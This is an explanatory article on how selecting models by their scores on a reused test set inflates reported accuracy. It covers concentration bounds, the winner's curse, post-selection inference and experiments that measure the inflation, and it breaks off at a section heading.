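# Selecting models on the test set: how reuse inflates reported performance, and what can be done

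## What a held-out test set guarantees, and when the guarantee fails

In machine learning, developers usually judge a model by its score on a test set, a collection of examples that were not used in training. The score is an estimate of how well the model will do on new examples of the same kind, which nobody can measure directly. Suppose a team trains 100 models to name the animal in a photograph, scores each of them on the same 10,000 test photographs and publishes the best result, 81.0% correct. That figure is probably too high, even though none of the models was trained on the test photographs. If every model would get exactly 80% of new photographs right, their test scores would still scatter around 80%, because some models would happen to do better on these particular photographs, and the team would publish the highest score. If the models make their mistakes independently, that score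 will be about one percentage point too high. The error can be much larger if the team uses early scores to design later models.

A difference of one percentage point is enough to matter, because thousands of applied papers a year emphasize improvements of that size or smaller, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes.

Developers fit models on a training set, use a validation set to choose among them, and estimate the chosen model's performance on a test set. The validation and test sets are both called holdout sets because neither is used for training. Developers often use the validation set to choose hyperparameters, which are settings, such as the learning rate, that they fix before training starts. The population is the distribution from which the test examples came, and the population performance of a model $f$, written $A(f)$, is its average score over that distribution.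 The model's test score is written $\hat{A}(f)$. Optimism is the difference $\hat{A}(f) - A(f)$, where higher scores are better.

Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, trace the split between training and test data to a set of 1,800 handwritten characters that Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky scanned at Bell Labs around 1959. Highleyman mailed the data on punch cards to Woody Bledsoe at Sandia Labs, who trained on characters from 40 of the 50 writers and tested on those from the other 10. The practice became standard in the late 1980s, when the US defence research agency DARPA began to grade its speech-recognition programme by scores on shared data. Researchers who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, summarises the resulting method as splitting the data,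 allowing anything on the training set, and ranking models on the test set. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt notes that practitioners put test sets on the internet, although statisticians had advised locking them in a vault.

### The guarantee for one fixed model

If a team chooses a single model before anyone scores it on the test set, and the $n$ test examples come independently from the population, the model has probability $A(f)$ of getting each example right. Its test score then behaves like the fraction of heads in $n$ independent flips of a coin that lands heads with probability $A(f)$. The expected score is exactly $A(f)$, so the expected optimism is zero, and statisticians call the score an unbiased estimate of $A(f)$.

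Any one test set can still give a score that is too high or too low. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits how often the error is large:

$$P\left(|\hat{A}(f) - A(f)| \ge t\right) \le 2e^{-2nt^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for $t$ gives a 95% margin of $\sqrt{\ln(40)/(2n)}$. With 10,000 examples, the margin is 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. If a fixed model scores 81.0%, the confidence interval for its population accuracy is therefore 79.6% to 82.4%. Intervals computed this way miss the population accuracy for at most one test set in twenty. The margin is 4.3 points with 1,000 examples and 13.6 points with 100. Halving the margin takes four times as many examples.

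These margins are somewhat wider than necessary, because the inequality holds for every accuracy. With 10,000 examples, the usual normal approximation gives a margin of about one point when the model is right half the time and about 0.6 points when it is right 90% of the time. *Dive into Deep Learning* reports that a one-point margin at 95% confidence requires 10,000 examples under the approximation and roughly 15,000 under a one-sided version of Hoeffding's bound.

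The formula does not include the model's size or training method, so a network with a billion parameters gets the same margin as a rule with two. Nagarajan (2021), in *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, points out that a held-out bound like this is about as tight as a bound can be, but does not explain why the model does well on new data. Models can be compared without that explanation, which is a large part of why a field with little theory about its own models relies so heavily on test sets.

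### Why the model must be independent of the test examples

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists three conditions that together justify reading a test score as an estimate of performance on new data. The evaluation data must be independent of the model, the examples must be independent draws from one distribution, and there must be enough of them. Reusing a test set can violate the first condition, and the proof of Hoeffding's inequality shows what goes wrong when it does.

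Let $Z_i$ be 1 if the model is right on example $i$ and 0 if it is wrong. For any positive number $\lambda$, Markov's inequality gives

$$P\left(\hat{A}(f) - A(f) \ge t\right) \le e^{-\lambda n t}\; E\left[\prod_{i=1}^{n} e^{\lambda (Z_i - A(f))}\right]$$

If the model is fixed, the $Z_i$ are independent, so the expectation of the product is the product of the $n$ expectations. Each expectation is at most $e^{\lambda^2/8}$, because $Z_i$ lies between 0 and 1 and has mean $A(f)$. Choosing $\lambda = 4t$ gives the bound $e^{-2nt^2}$, and adding the same bound for scores that are too low gives the factor of 2.

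When the choice of model depends on the test examples, whether the model is right on the first photograph depends, through that choice, on all the other photographs too. The expectation therefore no longer splits into separate factors. The mean of $Z_i$ also no longer equals $A(f)$, because the team chose the model partly for being right on these examples. In the extreme case, the "model" is a lookup table of the 10,000 test photographs and their labels. It scores 100%, and applying the inequality anyway would put its population accuracy above 98.6%, although it has no way to classify a new photograph.

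For any fixed model, at most 5% of possible test sets of 10,000 examples give a score more than 1.4 points from the model's true performance. But which test sets those are varies from model to model. A team that searches for the model with the highest score on one test set is therefore partly searching for a model whose performance that test set overstates.

Schmidt (2023) argues in *Testing for Overfitting* that a model must be fixed before it is measured on the data. This applies to hyperparameters as well as network weights, because choosing a learning rate by its holdout score is, probabilistically, much the same as fitting the model to the holdout by gradient descent. Hyperparameters are therefore tuned on a separate validation set, so that tuning inflates the validation score rather than the test score.

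Many teams don't use a separate validation set. Lecture slides from the University of Washington's *CSE 599 Empirical Foundations of Machine Learning* (2021) contrast the ideal workflow, which has training, validation and test sets, with the typical one, in which researchers download a public dataset with a fixed split, then tune and report on the same test set. *Dive into Deep Learning* teaches readers to keep the test set out of tuning, but its worked examples use the test portion of a clothing-image dataset as the validation set, though it labels the results as validation scores.

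### One model, a fixed list, or a feedback loop

How much of the guarantee still holds depends on how the team uses the test set. Hoeffding's inequality applies directly when the team scores one fixed model.

Suppose instead that the team finishes training all 100 models before it scores any. Each score is still an unbiased estimate for its own model, but the highest score is biased upward because the team picked it for being high. The list of models does not depend on the test set, so the inequality holds for each model, and adding up the 100 small probabilities of a large error bounds the probability that any score, including the highest, is far off. Hardt and Recht give an error of order $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$ for $k$ models, which grows very slowly with $k$. For 100 models and 10,000 examples, the margin that covers all of them at once is about 2.0 points, up from 1.4 for a single model.

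Suppose instead that the team scores 50 models, studies the results and designs the other 50 accordingly. This is adaptive reuse, which means evaluating a new model on a test set whose earlier scores influenced how that model was made. The full list of models was not fixed before the test set was used, so adding up the probabilities for the 100 models actually scored no longer gives a guarantee. In the worst case, according to Hardt and Recht, the error grows like $\sqrt{k/n}$. The number of evaluations is therefore a poor guide on its own. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse (2019)* likewise says that how an analyst consults a test set matters as well as how often.

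The University of Cambridge's course notes page *Dataset splitting* gives an example of a student comparing two methods on 100 test items. The rival method gets 68% and the student's own gets 64%. The student changes a setting and gets 62%, keeps trying, and reaches 77% after eight experiments, then stops and reports that result. Some of the gain may be real. But with 100 items, the margin for even one fixed model is 13.6 points, which is wider than the gain from 64% to 77%, and the student also chose when to stop.

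Collecting a new test set whenever a choice depends on earlier results is always a valid remedy. Dwork, Feldman, Hardt and colleagues (2015) wrote in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that it was the only general approach known to be safe until methods for safe reuse appeared. However, it can require many labelled examples. A formula in *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives a total of about 4.1 million for estimating the performance of 100 successive models, all to within one point with 95% confidence, compared with about 18,000 for a single model. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that dependence between models and test data does not always ruin the estimate, although theory can then rule out only much larger errors.

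### Why hiding the labels is not enough

Competition organisers commonly keep the test labels secret and return only a score. This prevents anyone from training on the labels directly, but later models can still depend on the test set, because the score is computed from the labels and so carries information about them. In a task with yes-or-no answers and 10,000 test examples, if a competitor changes the answer to one example and resubmits, accuracy rises or falls by 0.01 percentage points, and the direction reveals the correct label.

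A competitor can do this unintentionally. Keeping the changes that raise the score and dropping the rest uses the same information, only less efficiently. Hardt and Recht model this as an interaction in which an analyst never sees the data and can only request the score of one model after another. The analyst's $k$-th model can reflect at least $k-1$ bits of information about how the earlier ones did.

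Kaggle, a company that has run hundreds of machine-learning competitions, deals with the problem by keeping two secret test sets. It uses one to score the public leaderboard during the contest and the other only at the end, to choose the winner. The second set therefore has no influence on the models it is used to score. The winner's score is still slightly inflated because it is the highest of many.

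### Contamination and distribution shift

A model can also do worse on new data than on the test set for reasons unrelated to selection. One is contamination, the presence of test examples or their answers in the training data. Contamination also breaks the independence condition, but it does so through training, so it can affect even a single model that is scored only once. The 100 animal classifiers were not contaminated, since none of them trained on a test photograph. The two problems need different remedies, because removing leaked examples from the training data does not stop developers from reporting the best of many scores. In the essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt describes a broader version of the problem for models that train on huge crawls of the web. Evaluators do not know what data such a model trained on, and a weaker model may score higher because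 its training data had more in common with the test. Hardt suggests training all the models on the same task-specific data before comparing them.

The other is distribution shift, where the test set and the new data come from different populations. The test score may still be accurate for its own population. Hardt and Recht give the example of the source material for MNIST, a well-known set of handwritten digits. The original training digits came from US Census Bureau employees and the test digits from high-school students. A test score on that split would have been a fair estimate for students but possibly a poor one for census staff. MNIST's creators mixed the two groups before splitting the data again.

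In practice the causes arrive together. Suppose researchers collect a new test set and an old model scores lower on it. The slides from the University of Washington break the drop into three parts. With $\hat{A}_{\text{old}}$ and $\hat{A}_{\text{new}}$ for the two test scores, and $A_{\text{old}}$ and $A_{\text{new}}$ for performance on the populations behind them,

$$\hat{A}_{\text{old}} - \hat{A}_{\text{new}} = (\hat{A}_{\text{old}} - A_{\text{old}}) + (A_{\text{old}} - A_{\text{new}}) + (A_{\text{new}} - \hat{A}_{\text{new}})$$

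The first bracket is the optimism of the old score, from selection, contamination or luck. The second is distribution shift, and the last is the sampling error of the new set. Hoeffding's inequality applies to the last because the model existed before the new examples did. Suppose the score falls from 81% to 74% on 10,000 new photographs. At 95% confidence, sampling error on the new set accounts for at most 1.4 points of the fall, so optimism and shift together account for at least 5.6. We can't tell from the two scores alone how much of that is optimism and how much is shift.

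## How choosing the best of many models inflates its score

Suppose a team trains $k$ models $f_1, \dots, f_k$ before it scores any of them, and write each test score as population performance plus noise:

$$\hat{A}(f_j) = A(f_j) + \varepsilon_j$$

The noise $\varepsilon_j$ depends on which examples are in the test set. It averages zero for any fixed model on the list, but more than zero for the model with the highest score.

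### Why the winner's noise is positive on average

The highest score tends to belong to a model that was lucky on these examples. To prove it, let $w$ be the winner and $b$ the model with the best population performance. Then

$$\hat{A}(f_w) - A(f_w) \;\ge\; \hat{A}(f_w) - A(f_b) \;\ge\; \hat{A}(f_b) - A(f_b)$$

The first inequality holds because no model has better population performance than $b$, and the second because no model has a higher test score than $w$. The choice of $b$ does not depend on the test set, so the right-hand side averages zero, and the winner's expected optimism is at least zero. The argument holds regardless of how good the models are or how their errors are related. Ben-Haim gives this proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019), following a 2006 paper by the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler.

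If several models are equally good and their scores vary independently, the highest score overstates their true performance on average. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) shows this in an appendix by comparing the distribution of one score with that of the highest of $N$ scores. If one score falls below $x$ with probability $F(x)$, the highest falls below $x$ with probability $F(x)^N$, because all $N$ scores must do so. With two or more models, this probability is smaller than $F(x)$ whenever $F(x)$ is strictly between 0 and 1.

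Economists call this kind of inflation the winner's curse. If several companies bid for an oil lease that is worth the same to all of them, the highest bid tends to come from the company that most overestimated the lease's value. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, treats auctions and model selection as versions of one rule, and notes that among equally good candidates, the winner is the one with the largest error.

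### How large the effect is

With a test set of reasonable size, the noise is close to normally distributed, with standard deviation $\sigma = \sqrt{A(1-A)/n}$ for a model of accuracy $A$ on $n$ examples. If all the models are equally good, the winner's optimism is the largest of the $k$ noise terms. For any positive number $\theta$,

$$e^{\theta E[\max_j \varepsilon_j]} \;\le\; E\left[e^{\theta \max_j \varepsilon_j}\right] \;\le\; \sum_{j=1}^{k} E\left[e^{\theta \varepsilon_j}\right] = k\,e^{\theta^2\sigma^2/2}$$

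The first step is Jensen's inequality, and the second holds because a sum of positive numbers is at least as large as its largest term. Taking logarithms and dividing by $\theta$ gives a bound of $\ln(k)/\theta + \theta\sigma^2/2$. This is smallest at $\theta = \sqrt{2\ln k}/\sigma$, where it becomes

$$E\left[\max_j \varepsilon_j\right] \le \sigma\sqrt{2 \ln k}$$

*A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (De la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) gives a bound of this form for models that share a validation set, which holds even if the models' errors are correlated.

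For independent errors, the bound is roughly the right size but noticeably too high for realistic values of $k$. The web page *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives the exact average of the largest of 100 standard normal draws as 2.51, while the bound, $\sqrt{2 \ln 100}$, is 3.03. For 1,000 draws, an approximation from *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives 3.24, while the bound is 3.72.

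Suppose a team has 100 models that each get 90% of new examples right and make their mistakes independently. With 1,000 test examples, $\sigma$ is 0.95 percentage points, so the expected optimism is $2.51 \times 0.95$, or about 2.4 points, and the team would report about 92.4%. With 10,000 examples, $\sigma$ is 0.3 points and the expected optimism is 0.75 points. The same calculation gives the one-point error for the 100 animal classifiers, whose 80% accuracy makes $\sigma$ 0.4 points.

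The normal approximation is accurate at these sizes. *Inventing a coin-flip classifier* (2023) gives an expected best score of 91.35% for 100 classifiers with 90% accuracy tested on 3,000 examples, and 91.73% for 1,000 classifiers. The approximation gives 91.37% and 91.78%.

A team may also want a margin that holds with high probability, not just an average. Adding up Hoeffding's bound over all $k$ models, a step known as the union bound, gives $2k e^{-2nt^2}$. Setting that sum equal to $\delta$ and solving for $t$ gives

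$$t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, every score on the list, including the highest, is within $t$ of its true value. The table shows both quantities for models that all have 90% accuracy and independent errors, with $\delta = 0.05$.

| Models ($k$) | Expected largest noise, in units of $\sigma$ | $\sqrt{2\ln k}$ | Expected optimism, $n$ = 1,000 | Expected optimism, $n$ = 10,000 | 95% margin, $n$ = 1,000 | 95% margin, $n$ = 10,000 |
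|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 1.5 points | 0.46 points | 5.5 points | 1.7 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 2.4 points | 0.75 points | 6.4 points | 2.0 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 3.1 points | 0.97 points | 7.3 points | 2.3 points |

The margins are more than twice the expected optimism because they allow for unusually bad luck, errors in both directions and models of any accuracy. The margins and the expected optimism both depend only weakly on the number of models. Going from 10 models to 1,000 roughly doubles the optimism, and much of the growth comes early. *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics* (2023) likewise finds that the expected best result among equally predictive models rises quickly up to about 10 models and more slowly after that.

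Picking the maximum also makes the reported score more stable. In an example from *The random analyst* (2026), an estimate from one planned analysis of 100 observations has a standard deviation of 0.100. The highest of 2,981 such estimates has a standard deviation of about 0.033, but it is about 0.35 too high on average. Two teams that search equally hard on separate data therefore tend to report similar numbers, which can look like a successful replication.

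### When the models differ in quality

Choosing the best of many models inflates its score most when the models are equally good, because the winner is then the model whose score was raised most by noise. When the models differ in quality, the winner may have come first partly on merit, and noise has often raised its score by less.

*Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives results for three options whose true values are evenly spaced. Suppose three models have population accuracies of 89.7%, 90.0% and 90.3%, and a team scores them on 10,000 examples and picks the highest scorer. The gap between neighboring models then equals one standard deviation of the noise in a score. On average, the chosen model's score exceeds its population accuracy by 0.54 standard deviations, or 0.16 points, and the team picks the best model 73% of the time. If the three models were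 equally good, the average excess would be 0.25 points. If the gaps were three times as wide, it would be only 0.02 points, and the team would pick the best model 98% of the time. The original 2006 paper gave 0.22 standard deviations instead of 0.54 for the first case because of a simulation error, and Ben-Haim's notes still reproduce the old figures.

For longer lists, Arbuzov gives a formula that covers models whose population performances are themselves normally distributed. If their standard deviation is $\tau$, a share $\lambda = \tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$ of the variance in test scores reflects real quality, and the winner's expected optimism is

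$$\sigma\sqrt{1-\lambda}\; m_k$$

where $m_k$ is the expected largest of $k$ standard normal draws. Take 100 models whose accuracies are spread around 90% with a standard deviation of one point, and treat the noise as equally large for all of them. With 1,000 test examples, $\lambda$ is 0.53 and the optimism falls from 2.4 points to 1.6. The winner scores 93.5% on average and has a population accuracy of 91.8%, so its lead over the average model is a little more than half real. With 10,000 examples, $\lambda$ is 0.92 and the optimism is only 0.2 points.

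### Shared errors, small test sets and random seeds

Models that learn from the same data tend to fail on the same examples. Chen and Li (2026), in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, point out that versions of a language model adapted from one base model often succeed or fail together on the same prompts. If a test set contains unusually many hard examples, all of their scores fall, which does not change the winner. Suppose the noise in any two models' scores has correlation $\rho$. The noise then consists of a part common to all models and a separate part for each, and only the separate part, with standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$, creates optimism. With 1,000 test examples, a correlation of 0.75 cuts the optimism in half, from 2.4 points to 1.2. The union bound does not depend on the correlation, so its margin stays at 6.4 points.

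Small test sets have the opposite effect. Optimism shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, and de la Pena and colleagues conclude that it is mainly a small-sample problem. With only 100 test examples, the best of 100 independent models of 90% accuracy would score 96.7% on average. (The normal formula gives 97.5%, because it ignores the ceiling at 100%.)

Choosing the best of many models would help to explain a pattern in published research. In *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2024) examined studies that used machine learning to detect conditions such as Alzheimer's disease and schizophrenia. They found that larger studies reported lower accuracy, although more data should make a classifier better or at least no worse. They attribute this to overfitting and to journals and authors favouring high scores, both of which matter more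 when samples are small. This pattern alone is not enough to tell how much of the inflation arose within each study and how much came from deciding which studies to publish.

Teams can also select on noise without trying different designs. A number called the seed determines the random choices in training a neural network, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. A developer who trains the same network with many seeds and keeps the best result may be choosing among equally good models. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) reports a gap of nearly two points between the best and worst of 10,000 seeds for an image classifier, and about half a point on the larger ImageNet dataset. Computer-vision researchers commonly treat gaps of this size as significant. The paper also warns that researchers who keep tweaking a model may in effect be searching for a lucky seed.

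Scores on one test set cannot establish the paper's conclusion that some seeds are intrinsically better than others, because a seed may only suit those particular images. If 10,000 models were all equally good, with 90% accuracy, and made independent errors, their best and worst scores on 10,000 images would differ by about 2.3 points. The gap would be smaller if they shared errors. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) found that some pairs of seeds differed by more than one point on the test set of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. But for networks trained to convergence, the spread of scores closely matched a simulation in which each network made its errors independently. This suggests that most of a high-scoring seed's advantage would disappear on new images.

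### An inflated number, a worse choice and an unfair comparison

Optimism makes the reported number too high. A separate question is whether the team chose the wrong model. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, study companies that test several versions of a product and adopt the one with the best results, and they connect the two with an identity. In the notation used here,

$$\hat{A}(f_w) - A(f_w) = \left[\hat{A}(f_w) - A(f_b)\right] + \left[A(f_b) - A(f_w)\right]$$

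The left-hand side is the winner's optimism. The last bracket is the performance the team gives up by not choosing the best model, which decision theorists call regret. Regret is never negative, and it does not depend on the number the team reports.

The two can differ greatly in size. The next table uses the normal model from above, with 1,000 test examples and 100 models that average 90% accuracy.

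| Standard deviation of true accuracy | Winner's average score | Winner's true accuracy | Best model's true accuracy | Optimism | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 92.4% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 2.4 points | 0 points |
| 0.1 points | 92.4% | 90.0% | 90.3% | 2.4 points | 0.2 points |
| 0.5 points | 92.7% | 90.6% | 91.3% | 2.1 points | 0.7 points |
| 1 point | 93.5% | 91.8% | 92.5% | 1.6 points | 0.7 points |

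When the models are nearly equal, noise determines which one wins, so the winner's score is badly inflated, but the team loses little because any other choice would have been about as good. When the models are far apart, a wrong choice would sacrifice more performance, but noise seldom reverses a large gap. In this example, expected regret stays below about 0.7 points however widely the models are spread.

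The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) makes the same distinction. The optimizer's decisions may be perfectly good, but it is a mistake to believe the estimates that come with them. In simulations by Berman and colleagues, choosing the option with the highest average was the best way to keep regret low whenever the options differed. This depends on all the scores being about equally noisy. If a team scores some models on far fewer examples than others, those models are more likely to reach the top by luck, which makes the choice less reliable.

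A fresh test set gives an unbiased estimate of the winner's own performance, but on average it slightly underestimates the performance of the best model on the list, because the winner is on average somewhat worse than that model. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) proves a similar result for cross-validation, which repeatedly splits the data so that selection and evaluation use different parts. On average, the cross-validation estimate of the best option's value is never too high, whereas the highest sample average is never too low.

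Selection also distorts comparisons between teams that tested different numbers of models. Suppose one team tests 100 variants and reports the best score, while another tests only one. If all 101 models are equally good and their errors are independent, the first team will report the higher score about 99% of the time, by an average of 2.4 points with 1,000 test examples. If the second team's model were truly one point better, its score would still be about 1.4 points lower on average. Choosing between the two teams' models by their reported scores can therefore mean choosing the worse one, even if each team chose sensibly from its own models.

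Researchers can compare methods more fairly by estimating the best validation score each would reach after the same number of trials. *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021) used 10,000 simulations to compare three ways of calculating this estimate. One was unbiased. The other two were too low on average but varied less, and one of those two had the smallest mean squared error. Using the same number of trials doesn't remove the inflation, which is larger for methods whose scores vary more.

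An inflated score can also make a later improvement look smaller than it is. Chen and Li consider a developer who picks the best of several language models on a validation set, trains it further, and then compares the new version with the old one on the same examples. The old version's score is inflated because the developer selected it. If the new version's score keeps only part of that inflation, the comparison understates the improvement. In their experiments, this effect reduced the apparent gain by 1.07 to 1.75 percentage points. Chen and Li use it as a safeguard against adopting updates that make a model worse, though it also makes real improvements harder to detect. They prove that their test limits mistaken adoptions if the developer fixes the training recipes before seeing the validation scores.

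### Inference after model selection in statistics

Statisticians face a version of this problem when they use the same data to choose a model and to judge it. In regression, for example, an analyst may start with many possible predictors of an outcome, keep those with the strongest apparent effects, and then compute confidence intervals as if the list had been fixed in advance. The remaining predictors will look significant on the data the analyst used to pick them. The web page *Post-Model-Selection Inference* (2019) names a 1983 paper by David Freedman as the classic demonstration.

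In *Valid post-selection inference*, Berk, Brown and colleagues (2013) argue that ordinary confidence intervals fail after model selection because the selected model is itself random, since different data would have led to a different choice. Their remedy rests on an inequality they call trivial. Whatever predictors the analyst selects, the error in a selected coefficient, measured in standard errors, cannot exceed the largest such error among all coefficients in all the models the analyst could have selected. They therefore find a constant $K$ that this largest error stays below with 95% probability, and extend each confidence interval $K$ standard errors either side of the estimate. The intervals are valid for every selection procedure, including informal judgements the analyst never writes down.

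The union-bound margin for test scores uses the same reasoning, since a margin that covers all $k$ models covers the winner however the team picked it. But Berk and colleagues calculate $K$ from the predictors themselves, so it reflects how strongly the estimates are correlated. For example, ten predictors give 1,023 possible models with 5,120 coefficients between them, but if the predictors are uncorrelated, each has the same coefficient in every model that includes it, and only ten distinct errors remain. In general, with $p$ predictors, $K$ grows at a rate between $\sqrt{\log p}$ and $\sqrt{p}$.

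Intervals that cover every possible selection procedure are wider than most analysts need. Later methods narrow them by using information about how the selection was made or how close the candidates' scores were. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, present an interval for the winner that adapts to the amount of selection bias and allows any dependence between candidates. They name machine-learning model selection as a use. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, add randomness to the selection step and list top-ranked leaderboard models among their applications. *Post-Model-Selection Inference* favours the simpler approach of selecting on one part of the data and drawing conclusions from another.

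Berk and colleagues' guarantee also requires the analyst to specify the candidate models before looking at the outcomes. In regression this is easy, because the candidates are combinations of known predictors. A team that designs new models in response to test scores would have to list every model it might have built under any sequence of scores, which can be far more models than it actually tested.

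## Experiments that tune models on the test set

The formulas for the best of many models depend on how good the models are and how much their errors overlap, and developers rarely know either. Experimenters can measure the inflation directly by tuning models on one set of data and then scoring the winner on data they didn't use to choose it.

### Small samples and cross-validation

Some of the first clear measurements of how much tuning on the test set inflates reported performance came from medicine. In the early 2000s, cancer researchers were training classifiers on microarray data, which record the activity of thousands of genes in a few dozen patients. With so few patients, they could rarely set aside a separate test set, so they used cross-validation, which holds out each part of the data in turn. Some then reported the lowest cross-validated error they found while tuning.

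Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, tuned classifiers on at least 1,000 datasets of 40 artificial patients, 20 in each of two classes. They drew all 6,000 gene measurements from the same distribution for both classes, so no classifier could beat chance, and the tuned classifiers were wrong 50.0% of the time on 20,000 further artificial patients. But the lowest cross-validated error averaged 37.8% for a classifier with one hyperparameter to tune, and 41.7% for another with two. With the first classifier, this error was below 30% on 18.5% of the datasets, which a researcher could easily have taken for a promising diagnostic test.

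The bias is large mainly because the samples are small. With 40 patients and a true error of 50%, a single error estimate has a standard deviation of about 7.9 points, so biases of 12.2 and 8.3 points are only about 1.5 and 1.1 standard deviations. Repeating the tuning inside each round of cross-validation removed almost all of the bias.

Tuning on a small sample can also lead to a worse choice of model. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, generated 1,000 artificial datasets of 64 examples each and adjusted a classifier's hyperparameters step by step to reduce its cross-validated error. The cross-validated error fell throughout the search, but the true error fell for only the first 30 to 40 steps and then began to rise, because the later steps fitted the hyperparameters to chance patterns in the 64 examples.

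They then compared two versions of the same classifier on 13 standard datasets, most of them with a few hundred training examples. The simple version has one hyperparameter for how quickly a training example's influence fades with distance, and the flexible version has a separate one for each input feature. The flexible version can reproduce the simple one exactly, so with perfect tuning it would never do worse. After tuning, its average cross-validated score was better on 11 of the 13 datasets, but its average test error was worse on 10. On a heart-disease dataset with 170 training examples, it got 22.8% of the test cases wrong, compared with 16.7% for the simple version. On eight datasets, choosing by cross-validated score would have picked the flexible version even though the simple one had the lower test error, although on a few of these the difference in test error was tiny.

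A reanalysis of seven public collections of tuning runs gives an idea of how often this happens in practice. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, define overtuning as a loss of true performance during a search that keeps improving the validation score. Let $g_t$ be the configuration with the best validation score after $t$ trials. With higher scores better, their relative measure is

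$$\frac{\max_{s \le t} A(g_s) - A(g_t)}{\max_{s \le t} A(g_s) - A(g_1)}$$

The numerator is the performance lost by not stopping at the best of the successive leaders, and the denominator is the search's largest gain over the first configuration. A value of 0.1 means that the search lost a tenth of that gain, and a value above 1 means that the final choice was worse than the first configuration.

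Schneider and colleagues left out the 38.5% of runs in which tuning had improved test performance by less than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the ratio is unstable there. About 60% of the remaining runs showed no overtuning. Another 30% lost part of the gain, and a third of those lost less than a tenth of it. The last 10% were severe cases, with a ratio above 1. One collection showed almost no overtuning, while two showed it in more than half of their runs and severe cases in more than 15%. In the collection the researchers studied most closely, using 5,000 examples instead of 500 roughly halved the odds of overtuning.

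All these runs tuned on validation data and kept the test data separate. Overtuning therefore reduced the model's real performance without inflating the final test score.

### 36,000 models, each scored on two holdouts

The most direct comparison of test-tuning with ordinary validation tuning is *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, October 2026). Its five classification datasets are CIFAR-10, MNIST-1D (short signals modelled on handwritten digits), and three from GLUE, a collection of English-language tasks. In the GLUE datasets, a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), whether two sentences are paraphrases (MRPC), or whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA).

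For each dataset, the researchers took eight network architectures and repeated the following procedure 30 times with each:

1. Draw a training set at random, with replacement, from all the available examples. This leaves out about 37% of them. Split those in half to form a validation set and a test set.
2. Draw 30 random configurations of the hyperparameters, including the learning rate and the random seed.
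3. Train one model for each configuration and score it on both the validation set and the test set.
4. Find the model with the best validation score and the model with the best test score, and compare the test scores of the two.

This required 7,200 models per dataset and 36,000 in total. Both winners come from the same 30 models and differ only in the data used to choose them. The test-tuned winner can never have the lower test score, because it is the highest scorer on that set. The researchers also check that test-tuning wins more than half the time, counting ties as half a win. This is a weak check, because the share could not fall below one half.

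The average size of the gap is more informative. The validation and test sets are the same size and come from the same source, so models chosen on one are, on average, exactly as good as models chosen on the other. The average gap between their test scores is therefore entirely due to the optimistic bias from selecting on the test set.

The table gives the results in percentage points. The last column is the formula's result for the best of 30 equally good models with independent errors, using each dataset's average accuracy.

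| Dataset | Test examples | Average inflation | Range over eight architectures | Run-to-run standard deviation | Inflation for equal, independent models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.12 | 0.08 to 0.18 | 0.21 to 0.29 | 0.5 |
| CoLA | 1,763 | 0.62 | 0.20 to 0.85 | 0.76 to 0.97 | 1.8 |
| MRPC | 750 | 1.28 | 0.99 to 1.58 | 1.21 to 1.41 | 2.7 |
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 1.13 | 0.72 to 1.56 | 1.76 to 2.54 | 3.7 |
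| RTE | 509 | 1.80 | 1.26 to 2.81 | 1.75 to 2.73 | 4.2 |

The inflation is generally larger where the test set is smaller. Saidi and colleagues assume a similar pattern when correcting published accuracies, with overfitting inflating the average in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. On every dataset, the measured inflation is between a quarter and a half of what equal, independent models would give. This is expected when some configurations are better than others and the models share many of their errors. There was no gap in 48% of the CIFAR-10 runs and 41% of the MNIST-1D runs, nearly always because the same model won on both sets. Only 13% of the MRPC runs had no gap.

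Fregonara and colleagues also scored the chosen CIFAR-10 models on CIFAR-10.1, a separate set of 2,000 similar images. The models tuned on the validation set averaged 86.16%, and those tuned on the test set averaged 86.12%. The advantage of tuning on the test set had disappeared, as expected if it came from fitting the choice of model to that particular test set.

Lucky seeds, the subject of David Picard's *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, explain only part of the inflation. Depending on the dataset, the seed accounted for 16% to 28% of the measured importance of the hyperparameters, and the learning rate for 24% to 32%. Developers who tuned a model on the test set may therefore have selected on noise even if they fixed the seed in advance.

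### Inflation compared with run-to-run variation

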